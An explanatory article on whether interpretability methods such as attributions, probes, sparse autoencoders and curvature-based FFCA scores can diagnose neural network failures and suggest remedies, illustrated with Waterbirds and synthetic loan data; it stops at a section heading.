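# Whether Feature-Level Explanations Can Suggest How to Improve a Neural Network

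## What a feature-level explanation is and what it might recommend

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the network's outputs match a set of labelled examples. Nobody writes down the rule the network ends up following, and interpretability research tries to recover parts of it. A feature-level explanation, one common product of this research, identifies the properties of the input, or the patterns inside the network, that drive the outputs, and describes how they do so. People use these explanations to audit a model or to decide whether to trust it. Some researchers also treat an explanation as a diagnosis that suggests how to improve the network, for example by widening it, adding new training examples or changing the training objective. Any such change is a remedy.

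A small image-recognition problem shows why a developer might want a diagnosis. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard fifty-layer image network, until it classified every training image correctly. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the subgroup where it did worst, was 60.0%.

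The developer of this network could try a larger network, more data, longer training or a different objective. Researchers have tested versions of all these on Waterbirds, with very uneven results.

The first factor is size, which Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They varied the size of a simple classifier on top of a frozen image network, and weighted the training loss so that each group counted equally. A small version reached 73.4% accuracy on the worst group. Versions large enough to fit every training image reached at most 57.6%, although their average accuracy was higher. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs sorted by hair colour, they widened a whole ten-layer network, and worst-group accuracy fell from 74.4% at the smallest width to below 40%.

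More data did not reliably help either. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) doubled the Waterbirds training set with computer-generated images. Adding generic pictures of the two classes lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 70.5%, while adding the same number aimed at rare kinds of image raised it to 77.5%. Neither difference is large, given that the starting network's score had a standard deviation of 4.2 points across runs. Part of the gain came from a better-adapted image generator, since two other rules for choosing what to generate reached 75.6% and 76.1% with the same generator.

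Training for longer could correct almost nothing, since the network already got every training image right. Stopping early was worse, and cut the 2019 network's accuracy on the worst group to 6.7%. Changing the objective did help. Ordinary training minimises the loss, a penalty for errors, averaged over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst. On its own, it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%. Combined with early stopping, which had hurt the ordinary network, it raised accuracy to 86.0%.

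### Why the usual signals fall short here

A network's capacity is the range of functions it can represent, given its width, depth and design. A network underfits when it cannot match even its training examples, and the usual remedies are more capacity or longer training. It overfits when it matches those examples but does much worse on new ones, and the usual remedies are more data or limits on the weights, known as regularisation. Developers normally tell the two apart using learning curves, which plot error on training data and on held-out data during training.

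On Waterbirds, average accuracy is high on both training images (100%) and new ones (97.3%). Separate figures for each group show the fall from 100% to 60.0%, but not its cause. The likely cause is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Here the shortcut is the background, and researchers call the features of the bird itself the core features.

In their 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues argue that a network with ample capacity can classify the large groups by background and memorise the few exceptions. Their simulations support this: on artificial data with a strong shortcut and a 90% majority, larger models did worse than small ones on the worst group. When the researchers balanced the groups, or replaced the shortcut with noise, the larger models did better. Whether to build a larger network therefore depends on which features the network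 relies on. An average learning curve doesn't show this, which is a good reason to want a feature-level explanation.

### How explanation methods produce a reading

An input feature is a measurable property of the input, such as a column in a table or the patch of water behind a duck in an image. A learned feature is a pattern that the network represents internally, usually as a neuron or as a direction in its activations (the numbers that a layer computes for a given input). For example, the activations might shift along a particular direction whenever water appears. A reading is the concrete output of an explanation method, such as a score, a map or a list of features, which someone then has to interpret. Many of the readings in use come from attributions, probes and sparse autoencoders, though some researchers also compute scores from the curvature of a model's output.

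An attribution is a score for how much each input feature contributed to an output. The simplest version is the gradient, the rate at which the output $f(x)$ changes as one feature changes slightly. Integrated Gradients, a widely used alternative, starts from a baseline input $b$, often an all-black image, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\phi_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

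The scores for all features then sum to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property called completeness. SHAP, another popular method, has a similar property, but with the average output over a set of examples in place of $f(b)$. For an image, the scores form a heat map. High scores over the water and low scores over the duck would suggest that the network is using the shortcut.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to test whether they contain some information. The researcher runs labelled examples through the network, records one layer's activations, and fits a simple model such as logistic regression to predict the labels from them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, did this with images that place an easy digit above a harder picture. When the digit matched the label in every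 training image, the network relied on the digit and had 0% accuracy on the worst group. In two of three versions of the task, a probe could still identify the harder picture with high accuracy. Probes also yield directions such as the concept activation vector $v_C$, which *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes as the direction perpendicular to the boundary between activations for images with a concept and for images without it. The model's sensitivity to the concept is $\nabla h_k(a)\cdot v_C$, the rate at which the score $h_k$ for class $k$ rises as the activations $a$ move towards the concept.

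With a probe the researcher must know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, with no list of concepts supplied in advance. An encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into feature strengths $f_i(x)$, most of them zero. A decoder rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$, where $b$ is a learned constant vector and each $d_i$ is one feature's direction. Training minimises

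$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

so the SAE pays for inaccurate reconstruction and also for using many features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. On average fewer than 300 features were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). The researchers worked out what a feature stood for by looking at the inputs that activated it most; one responded to mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge. Over a whole dataset, the same reading gives feature coverage: the share of a chosen set of learned features that at least one example activates. Low coverage hints at what the data lacks.

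### Actionable interpretability

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability work as actionable if it produces insights about a model that "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives". Actions here are decisions that people would not have made without the insight. By this demanding standard, a developer who was going to photograph more ducks on land anyway has not acted on an explanation.

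Actionability varies along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action. Their example of a vague action is "could inform safety research"; an instruction to retrain the bird classifier's final layer on images where bird and background vary independently would be much more precise. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. A robot-learning study they cite is strong on validation. Agia and colleagues (2025) estimated which training demonstrations were harming the robot's performance, removed them, and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

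Most existing work is low on both dimensions, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), a companion to the paper. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. Orgad and colleagues still see value in exploratory work. They point to a 2021 study by Geva and colleagues that described certain network layers as a kind of memory and recommended no specific action. Others later used it to develop methods for editing the facts that a language model stores.

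### From a reading to a better network

For an explanation to improve a network in this sense, four things have to hold:

1. The reading is true of the model.
2. It singles out a cause of the failure.
3. That cause implies a remedy.
4. The remedy beats what the developer would have done anyway.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in the worst case over a rich class of models, attributions with two common properties, completeness and linearity, can do no better than random guessing at revealing how a model responds when a feature changes. For example, suppose $f(x) = x(1-x)$, with baseline 0 and input 1. The output is zero at both points, so completeness forces the attribution to be zero, yet at $x = 1$ the output is falling with slope −1. The paper also reports failures on eight standard datasets. *The Attribution Impossibility*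 (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and in Waterbirds, bird and background are correlated by design.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more frequent than others. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance. This makes SAEs less useful for finding gaps in a dataset, because those gaps concern rare features. On real language models, SAEs with parts fixed at or near random values scored almost as well on interpretability as fully trained ones (0.87 against 0.90), so meaningful-looking features are only weak evidence that the network uses them.

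An accurate explanation of what a network represents may still miss what causes its output. A probe shows that information is present in a layer, but not whether the network uses it. Concept scores can also mislead. Gupta and Narayanan describe a test by Goyal and colleagues in which colour always accompanied the orientation of some bars, so colour would get a high score even in a model that had learned to classify by orientation. Settling such cases takes an intervention, which is the kind of control that scientific standards for interpretations would require. Kirichenko and colleagues did this on Waterbirds by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey at test time. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but the backgrounds were overriding that information.

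If the network has already learned the core features, as this diagnosis implies, the developer can keep the network and retrain only its final layer, which weighs the features against one another, on a small set of images with balanced groups. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. However, according to a theoretical result in *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the core features well only if they are much less noisy than the shortcut. Otherwise, retraining the final layer helps little. Another remedy is to change the architecture or pretraining. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that these choices greatly affect the quality of the learned features, and used this finding to help reach 97% worst-group accuracy.

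The explanation's value depends on how well a developer could do without it. A behavioural baseline is a way of choosing the remedy from errors and loss curves alone, without looking inside the model. Group DRO qualifies, since a developer could choose it after seeing accuracy broken down by group. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, it scored 91.4% on Waterbirds, 1.5 points below last-layer retraining, but did better on CelebA (88.9% against 88.3%) and on a language task (77.7% against 74.7%). The diagnosis mostly reduced the training and labelling needed, since last-layer retraining updates only one layer and requires group labels only for a small validation set. Orgad and colleagues want comparisons with ordinary methods such as fine-tuning to become routine, and complain that researchers too often grade interpretability methods only against each other.

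Explanation-based methods can also outperform the alternatives. *Mind the Tail* (Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE to choose which Waterbirds images to train on, giving priority to features that the images already chosen covered poorly. The SAE was applied to the activations of a separate image network, so it described the data and not the classifier's reasoning. With a tenth of the images, this selection gave 68.6% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 52.3% for a random tenth. Two methods that rank images by the classifier's behaviour during training gave 31.0% and 31.6%. With half the images, the SAE method no longer led, at 79.3% compared with 79.4% for a method that spreads its choices as widely as possible.

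## Reading capacity and overfitting from the curvature of a model's output

An attribution gives each input feature a single score, which can hide different kinds of influence. A feature might push the output up steadily, push it up and then down, or matter only in combination with another feature. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (Najafi, Luo and Liu, 2025) separates these cases by measuring the slope of a model's output along each feature and how that slope changes. The paper also tracks these measurements through training and suggests remedies based on them, such as using a larger network or stopping training earlier. This makes its method, FFCA, an unusually direct attempt to use explanations to improve a model.

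### From a trained network to four scores

FFCA analyses a single number, $f(x)$. In regression, this is the model's prediction. In classification, it is the predicted class's score before the model converts scores into probabilities.

The features need a common scale because a slope per dollar of income isn't comparable with a slope per year of age. Najafi and colleagues subtract each feature's mean, divide by its standard deviation, and then replace each value with its rank, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They don't change the network's weights. However, ranking can make a linear effect look strongly curved. Suppose the applicant at rank $u$ earns $u^2$, in some unit, and the output equals income. The output is then linear in income, but as a function of rank it is $u^2$, which has an average slope of 1 and a second derivative of 2.

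The next step changes the network's activation functions. Many networks use the ReLU, which turns a number $z$ into $\max(0,z)$. A ReLU network's output consists of flat pieces joined at creases, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, and there is no curvature to measure. During the analysis, FFCA replaces each ReLU with a rounded version called Softplus:

$$s_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right)$$

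The idea of replacing ReLU with Softplus comes from *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020), which cites a proof that the swap barely changes a trained network's outputs or its first-order attributions. That result covers slopes but not curvature, which the swap creates. A larger $\beta$ makes Softplus bend more sharply, because its second derivative peaks at $\beta/4$ when $z=0$ and fades over a distance of roughly $1/\beta$. Doubling $\beta$ therefore doubles the peak curvature and halves its width, so the score at any particular input can change a lot.

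In *SmoothHess*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) show how much this can matter. They trained a ReLU network to memorise a function of two inputs whose interaction has a different strength in each quadrant: 5, 3, 12 and −10, which average 2.5. At the point where the quadrants meet, smoothing that treats all directions equally should give 2.5. Softplus gave this value only over a short range of $\beta$, somewhere between 100 and about 3,000. Their method, which averages over random Gaussian shifts of the input, gave about 2.5 at all but the smallest amounts of smoothing. Najafi and colleagues mention this method as a possible replacement for Softplus but do not report which $\beta$ they used.

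Finally, FFCA computes derivatives at a sample of inputs and summarises them in four scores for each feature $i$:

$$\text{Impact: } I_i=\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right| \qquad \text{Volatility: } V_i=\mathrm{Var}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

$$\text{Non-linearity: } N_i=\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\right| \qquad \text{Interaction: } X_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right|$$

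Impact is the average steepness of the output along a feature, and Volatility is how much that slope varies from one input to another. Non-linearity measures how much the output bends along the feature, and Interaction measures how much the feature's slope depends on the other features. Interaction takes the most computation because it needs a derivative for every pair of features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values and more than 11 billion pairs, so FFCA leaves Interaction out by default and, for images, estimates it between blocks of pixels.

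A small function shows what the scores add. Take $f=2a+3b^2+4cd$, with four independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| Feature | Slope | Impact | Volatility | Non-linearity | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $2$ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $b$ | $6b$ | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| $c$ | $4d$ | 2 | 1.33 | 0 | 4 |
| $d$ | $4c$ | 2 | 1.33 | 0 | 4 |

Both $a$ and $c$ have an Impact of 2, so a method that reported only average steepness could not tell them apart. But $a$ always has the same effect, whereas $c$ has no effect when $d$ is zero, and of the two, only $c$ has an Interaction score. The table also shows that Volatility is not an independent property. A feature's slope can vary only if the output curves along that feature or the feature interacts with another, so any model that learns $b$, $c$ and $d$ correctly must have some Volatility.

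Najafi and colleagues then sort features into eight "archetypes" according to which scores are high. A Simple Workhorse has high Impact and little else, a Hidden Interactor has high Interaction but low Impact, and a Volatile Specialist has high Volatility. They give no numerical cut-offs for "high". Most of their advice about the archetypes is to draw further plots. The exception is their suggestion to remove Noise Candidates, which are features with four low scores.

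On simple problems, FFCA's scores reflect what a network has learned. Najafi and colleagues trained a network on invented loan data in which the length of an applicant's credit history mattered almost entirely through its interaction with the number of recent credit inquiries. SHAP gave credit history a high score of 7.56, and FFCA gave it a clear Interaction score of 2.45. When they trained a second network on new data generated without the inquiries, the SHAP score fell to 0.44, as expected from the Interaction score. FFCA's scores hardly changed when they added random noise to a trained network's weights. They did not check whether retraining from a different starting point or choosing a different $\beta$ changes the scores.

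### Flat scores and the advice to enlarge the network

When a network performs poorly, Najafi and colleagues advise checking how Non-linearity and Interaction changed during training. If both stayed flat, the network is probably too simple, and they recommend making it deeper or wider. They reason that a network cannot learn a non-linear effect or an interaction that it lacks the capacity to represent.

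They tested this on another invented credit-loan dataset, with one feature that had a simple effect and two designed to interact. They measured performance by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target that a model explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. A small network reached an $R^2$ of only 0.25, and its Interaction scores stayed flat. A larger network reached 0.99, and its Interaction scores were more than ten times as high and concentrated on the intended pair.

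However, the larger network's Interaction scores also stayed near zero for about 60 epochs (passes through the training data) before rising steeply, and most of its improvement came with that rise. A developer who applied the rule at epoch 50 would have seen weak performance and flat Interaction scores, and would have replaced a network that only needed more training. Najafi and colleagues warn against expecting interactions early in training, but they do not specify how long to wait.

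Noise in the data can produce the same reading. Suppose the target is $y=2a+\varepsilon$, where $a$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ is noise with a variance of 1. The predictable part has a variance of $4/12=1/3$, so even a perfect model has an $R^2$ of only $\tfrac{1/3}{1/3+1}=0.25$. Its Non-linearity and Interaction are zero because the true relationship is a straight line. The small credit-loan network has the same $R^2$ and the same flat scores, but here a larger network could not do better.

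The type of network matters as well as its size. In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) propose that in some architectures training leaves the curvature unchanged along certain input directions. They set a simple classification problem on a plane within a high-dimensional space. Residual networks, a common design for images, failed to generalise for some orientations of the plane, while plain multilayer networks did not have this problem. If a network's design is what holds the curvature fixed, changing the design may help more than adding width.

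Lack of capacity alone also cannot explain one result on real data. On the Bike Sharing dataset, where the task is to predict demand for rental bikes, Najafi and colleagues' small network had a negative $R^2$, meaning that it did worse than always predicting the mean. A network can represent the mean with one adjustable constant, so even a small network has enough capacity to do that. Training may have gone wrong, or the validation data may have differed from the training data.

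Even a correct diagnosis may not help a developer much. A final $R^2$ of 0.25 already showed that the small network had failed, and training a larger one is both the remedy and the obvious test. The small network's curvature scores did not clearly identify the missing interaction, which would have been more useful. Najafi and colleagues describe those scores as muddled, and the pair stood out clearly only in the scores of the larger network, which had already solved the problem. They also compared just two sizes, without giving the widths, and did not try other remedies on the small network. Determining whether a network has too little capacity or too little data requires experiments that vary one and hold the other fixed.

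### Turning scores into new inputs

An Interaction score can also suggest an extra input for a different model. Najafi and colleagues tested this on loan data whose target depended only on curved and interacting effects. They trained a small network purely for diagnosis and computed these scores:

| Feature | Impact | Volatility | Non-linearity | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 3.37 | 4.07 | 6.94 | 0.32 |
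| Risk of loan purpose | 4.21 | 2.45 | 0.66 | 6.90 |
| Number of recent inquiries | 2.19 | 2.19 | 0.56 | 5.34 |
| Employment stability | 1.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

They then used ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. Its $R^2$ was 0.0093 on the original features. They added the square of the debt-to-income ratio because its Non-linearity was high, and the product of loan purpose and inquiries because these had the two highest Interaction scores. These two extra inputs raised the $R^2$ to 0.6970.

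This is the best evidence in the paper that an FFCA reading can lead to an improvement, because the researchers chose a specific change based on the scores and measured the result. But when a linear model fails, a statistician would often add squares and products of the features even without FFCA. Four features have only four squares and six products, and the ridge penalty exists partly to cope with surplus inputs. Adding all ten terms would have been an easy control, and would have included both of the terms that FFCA suggested. Najafi and colleagues do not report this control, so the jump from 0.0093 to 0.6970 shows that the added terms helped, but not that FFCA was useful for finding them.

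FFCA could be more helpful when there are many features. A table with 100 columns has 5,050 squares and pairwise products, and fitting them all takes far more data than fitting a few useful ones. The method doesn't save much computation, though, since the full Interaction analysis requires 5,050 second derivatives at every sampled input.

The choice of terms also involved some judgement. Employment stability had an Interaction score 1.63 times its Impact, almost the same ratio as loan purpose (1.64), yet it received no product term. Each pair of features contributes equally to both features' Interaction scores, so if the dataset has only these four features, at least 1.64 of employment stability's score of 2.04 must come from its pairing with loan purpose. Adding the product of these two features was the natural next step and might have recovered some of the remaining 30% of the variation.

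### Volatility as a warning of overfitting

Najafi and colleagues treat a sudden, sustained rise in average Volatility across all features as a sign of overfitting. They say it can appear before validation performance drops, and that it is a signal to consider stopping early, lowering the learning rate or regularising more strongly. The rationale is that a network fitting noise has to bend its output sharply to pass through individual training examples.

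Their evidence comes from the larger network on Bike Sharing. Average Volatility was stable at first and began to climb around epoch 100 to 120. Validation $R^2$ stopped improving at about epoch 120, so a developer watching the validation curve would have stopped at about the same time. Najafi and colleagues did not compare a network stopped at the spike with one stopped by the usual method, nor did they try stronger regularisation, so the remedy remains untested. Volatility later fell again, which they interpret as the network having finished overfitting, so on their account both a rise and a fall can indicate overfitting.

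In the credit-loan experiment, Volatility also rose and then levelled off, while $R^2$ climbed to 0.99. Najafi and colleagues rightly read this rise as "the successful learning of complex functions", because learning a curved function requires Volatility to rise. In the worked example, the true function has an average Volatility of about 1.4, so a network that starts out almost flat must increase its Volatility from near zero to about 1.4 to learn the function perfectly. Volatility also depends on the scale of the output, and quadruples if every prediction doubles. Classifiers can keep increasing their scores long after they classify every training example correctly, which would raise Volatility without changing the shape of the function.

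A related line of research reads overfitting from the complexity of a network's function without taking derivatives, and so without needing Softplus. Researchers divide an input into about ten parts, such as patches of an image or words in a sentence, and record the network's output with every possible combination of parts hidden. With $v(x_T)$ as the output when only the parts in $T$ are visible, the interaction among a set of parts $S$ is

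$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(x_T)$$

This is the effect that appears only when all the parts in $S$ are present. The interaction's order is the number of parts in $S$. For $f=2a+3b^2+4cd$, with every input equal to 1 and hidden inputs set to zero, the first-order interactions are $I(\{a\})=2$ and $I(\{b\})=3$, and the only second-order interaction is $I(\{c,d\})=4$. The full method also includes OR interactions, which need only one of the parts to be present.

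In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tracked these interactions in seven networks trained on six datasets. Early in training, the networks lost the complex interactions from their random initial weights and built up simple ones. Later, they learned interactions of gradually increasing order. This supports the point about the credit-loan test because it suggests that networks normally lack complex interactions early in training.

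The shift to higher orders came as the gap between training and test loss began to widen. It cannot count as an earlier warning than the gap, because the researchers used the widening gap to mark the start of the second phase. Stopping training then would also have been premature, since test accuracy was still rising.

The method may be more useful for individual examples. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave a small fraction of the training images wrong labels, the networks relied on interactions of much higher order for those images than for the others. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) suggests removing overfitted examples from the training set or using interactions to guide early stopping on hard examples, but does not test either idea.

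Later work supports the link between complexity and poor generalisation. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) describes adding increasing amounts of non-generalisable patterns to a network and finding a matching increase in the interactions that the method classes as non-generalisable. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, trained two copies of an image network on separate halves of a dataset and looked for interactions common to both. The copies shared more than 70% of the effect of first-order interactions but only 32.75% at order six. Since almost a third was still shared at order six, a remedy that suppressed every complex interaction would remove useful patterns too. As with Volatility, nobody has shown that stopping training on this signal produces a better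 network than stopping on validation loss.

### Injected shortcuts and leaked labels

Najafi and colleagues also planted faults in the California Housing dataset, where the task is to predict house prices, to see whether FFCA could identify them. In one experiment, they added a feature that matched the price in the training data but was random noise in the validation data. The network's $R^2$ was 0.974 in training and −1.595 in validation. In the other, they added a noisy copy of the price, a leaked label that would not be available when the model is in use. Here $R^2$ was 0.996 on both sets.

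Average Volatility spiked early and then declined in both experiments. The two faults need different responses, and the proposed procedure distinguishes them by the validation $R^2$, which a developer would have had anyway. Najafi and colleagues attribute the spike in the shortcut experiment to a conflict between the signals in the training and validation data. That conflict cannot have caused the spike if, as is standard, the network never trained on the validation data.

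The scores for individual features do indicate which ones are responsible for the failure. The leaked label's Impact rose sharply from the start of training, while the other features stayed undeveloped. This shortcut ended up classified as a Volatile Specialist, which Najafi and colleagues call the "fingerprint" of this failure. But on a dataset of wine chemistry, they classify alcohol and proline the same way and treat them as genuine markers of wine type. A high Volatility score therefore cannot show by itself that a feature is a shortcut.

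A table of correlations would probably have revealed both faults. The injected shortcut correlates with the price in the training data but not in the validation data, and the leaked label correlates almost perfectly in both. Neither a correlation nor a curvature score can show whether a near-perfect predictor is a leak or just a very good feature. Someone has to check where the column came from and whether it will be available when the network is used. Najafi and colleagues do not report retraining either network without the planted feature.

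### The foreground ratio on Waterbirds

Waterbirds is a harder test because every image contains the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues classed seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The new backgrounds show an ocean, a lake or one of two kinds of forest. The training set is skewed, but the validation and test sets split each class equally between land and water backgrounds, so the background doesn't match the bird in half of their images. This provides enough examples to measure accuracy on the rare groups reliably.

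Najafi and colleagues trained a simple convolutional network on Waterbirds and computed the Impact of each part of the image. Their foreground ratio divides the Impact in a central crop by the Impact in the surrounding area. They also measured the distance between the Impact's centre of mass and the middle of the image. If the network is shifting its reliance from the bird to the background, the ratio should fall and the distance should grow.

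| Epoch | Foreground ratio | Distance from centre | Minority accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.154 | 4.16 | 0.212 | 0.572 |
| 5 | 0.702 | 3.41 | 0.322 | 0.681 |
| 9 | 0.403 | 4.27 | 0.299 | 0.656 |
| 15 | 0.388 | 4.93 | 0.299 | 0.643 |
| 20 | 0.356 | 4.77 | 0.302 | 0.649 |

They conclude that the network began by attending to the birds and drifted to the background, and that this drift became dominant at epoch 9. The accuracy figures do not follow this pattern. Over the whole run the ratio fell by 69%, while accuracy on the minority images, where background and bird disagree, rose from 0.212 to 0.302. The largest gain came between epochs 1 and 5, while the ratio fell by 39%. Minority accuracy fell by only 2.3 percentage points between epochs 5 and 9 and hardly changed after that. The two attention measures also conflict between epochs 1 and 5, when the ratio indicates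 movement towards the background but the distance indicates movement towards the centre.

The network's accuracy at epoch 1 is another problem for this account. The network was supposedly focused on the birds then, but it classified only 21.2% of minority images correctly, when guessing between the two classes would be right half the time. A network that does much worse than chance on mismatched images may already be using the background.

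Class imbalance could also explain part of the result. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 5% of the waterbirds in the training set, so roughly 1,100 of the 4,795 images show waterbirds. A network that predicted "landbird" too often would do badly on waterbirds on land, whichever part of the picture it used. Accuracy for each of the four combinations of bird and background would help to separate these explanations, but Najafi and colleagues report only one minority figure.

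It is unclear which images that figure covers. If it covered all mismatched images in the standard validation set, overall accuracy at epoch 5 could be at most $0.5\times 0.322+0.5\times 1=0.661$. The reported value is 0.681, so either "minority" refers to a narrower group or Najafi and colleagues split the data differently.

The ratio is also crude, because the central crop contains water and trees as well as the bird, and a bird's wings or tail may fall outside it. The original bird photographs come with outlines, so a more exact measure was possible. Replacing the background at test time, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, would have tested directly whether the network depended on the background.

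Najafi and colleagues did not try a remedy on Waterbirds, and their advice for a spike in Volatility could do harm there. Sagawa and colleagues found that a much stronger penalty on the weights cut an ordinarily trained network's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%, and stopping after one epoch cut it further. The strongly penalised network could no longer fit every training image, and it fitted the rare ones poorly, with only 35.7% training accuracy on the worst group. With group DRO, which gives priority to whichever group is doing worst, the same penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6%. Regularisation helped only when the objective protected the rare groups, and neither a Volatility curve nor a foreground ratio would show that.

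### Follow-up and replication

No one appears to have independently replicated these experiments, and anyone who tried would have to guess the network widths and the value of $\beta$. The paper also shows signs of haste. The caption of its main Waterbirds figure still includes an instruction to replace placeholder images, and the bibliography lists the wrong co-authors for *SmoothHess*.

A software package, *FFCA*, has since been released on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Its PyPI page describes it as an early test release that works with several kinds of network, including transformers. It comes with example analyses of tumour data, small photographs, a climate model and a small language model. These show that the scores can be computed quickly on larger systems, with an approximation to Interaction that runs about 150 times faster at 12,288 features. The examples do not include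 Waterbirds or any of the credit-loan experiments.

The package makes some of the rules more precise. It flags a shortcut when the foreground ratio is below 0.5, and recommends rebalancing the data or using augmentation (altered copies of the training images) to break the link between background and label. These fixes suit the problem better than stopping early.

Its overfitting rule compares average Volatility at the last saved checkpoint with the median of earlier checkpoints. The rule could wrongly flag a network that learns its interactions late, as the successful credit-loan network did, and it could miss a spike that has already subsided, as the one on Bike Sharing had.

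The leak detector flags a feature whose Impact is more than three standard deviations above the mean and whose Non-linearity and Interaction are low. If the package calculates the mean and standard deviation across features in the usual way, the detector cannot flag anything in tables with few features, because no value in a set of $n$ can lie more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations above the mean. California Housing with one planted feature has nine columns, so the limit is 2.83 and the detector would miss the leak in the paper's own experiment.

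The package's list of findings does not include advice to enlarge a network. Its "capacity" message appears only when the mix of archetypes looks healthy, and it requires no action. Only one finding includes advice about changing the model's size. It applies when many features have almost no Impact, and the advice is to make the network smaller or check for underfitting.

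## Telling too little capacity from too little data

Najafi and colleagues read flat curvature scores as a sign that a network was too small, but noisy data or a short training run can flatten the scores too. Other explanation methods share this problem. An attribution near zero shows at most that the network ignores a feature, not why. The reason matters because some remedies take much more work than others. A developer has to train a wider network from scratch, or collect and label new examples, but can refit a badly weighted final layer in minutes.

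### Three kinds of excess error

Learning theory sorts a network's error by where it arises. Let $L(f)$ be the average loss of a predictor $f$ on new examples. Even the best conceivable predictor, $f^*$, has some loss, because inputs rarely determine the answer completely. For a network with $N$ weights and $D$ training examples, let $f_N$ be the best function that any setting of the weights could produce, $\hat f_{N,D}$ the one that fits the training examples most closely, and $\bar f_{N,D}$ the one that training actually reaches. Then

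$$L(\bar f_{N,D}) = L(f^*) + \underbrace{L(f_N)-L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{L(\hat f_{N,D})-L(f_N)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{L(\bar f_{N,D})-L(\hat f_{N,D})}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

Approximation error arises when the network's design rules out the best function, and the remedy is more capacity or a more suitable architecture. Estimation error comes from having a limited sample, and the remedy is more data or stronger regularisation. Optimisation error arises when training falls short of what the network and the data allow, and it can be reduced by longer training or a better optimiser. None of these remedies reduces $L(f^*)$, which falls only if the network receives new input variables. All the remaining loss is of this kind for the perfect model of the noisy straight line, which had an $R^2$ of only 0.25.

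Hoffmann and colleagues derive a similar sum in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a study of how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. They combine estimation and optimisation error into one term, because a language model is typically trained on each piece of text only once and never fits its training data as closely as it could.

The three parts are less separate than they look in the equation. Optimisation error can be negative, since a network whose training stops before it fits the noise may do better on new data than the one that fits the training data best. Estimation error often grows with capacity, because a richer set of functions contains more that match the sample by chance. Doubling the width can therefore reduce approximation error but increase estimation error.

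The sum also does not locate a fault inside the network. On Waterbirds, the failure on rare groups is mostly estimation error, since the network fits every training image and the same architecture can do much better. This suggests too little data. But the sum is the same whether the network lacks features for recognising birds or has them and gives them too little weight.

### Four reasons why a feature may have no influence

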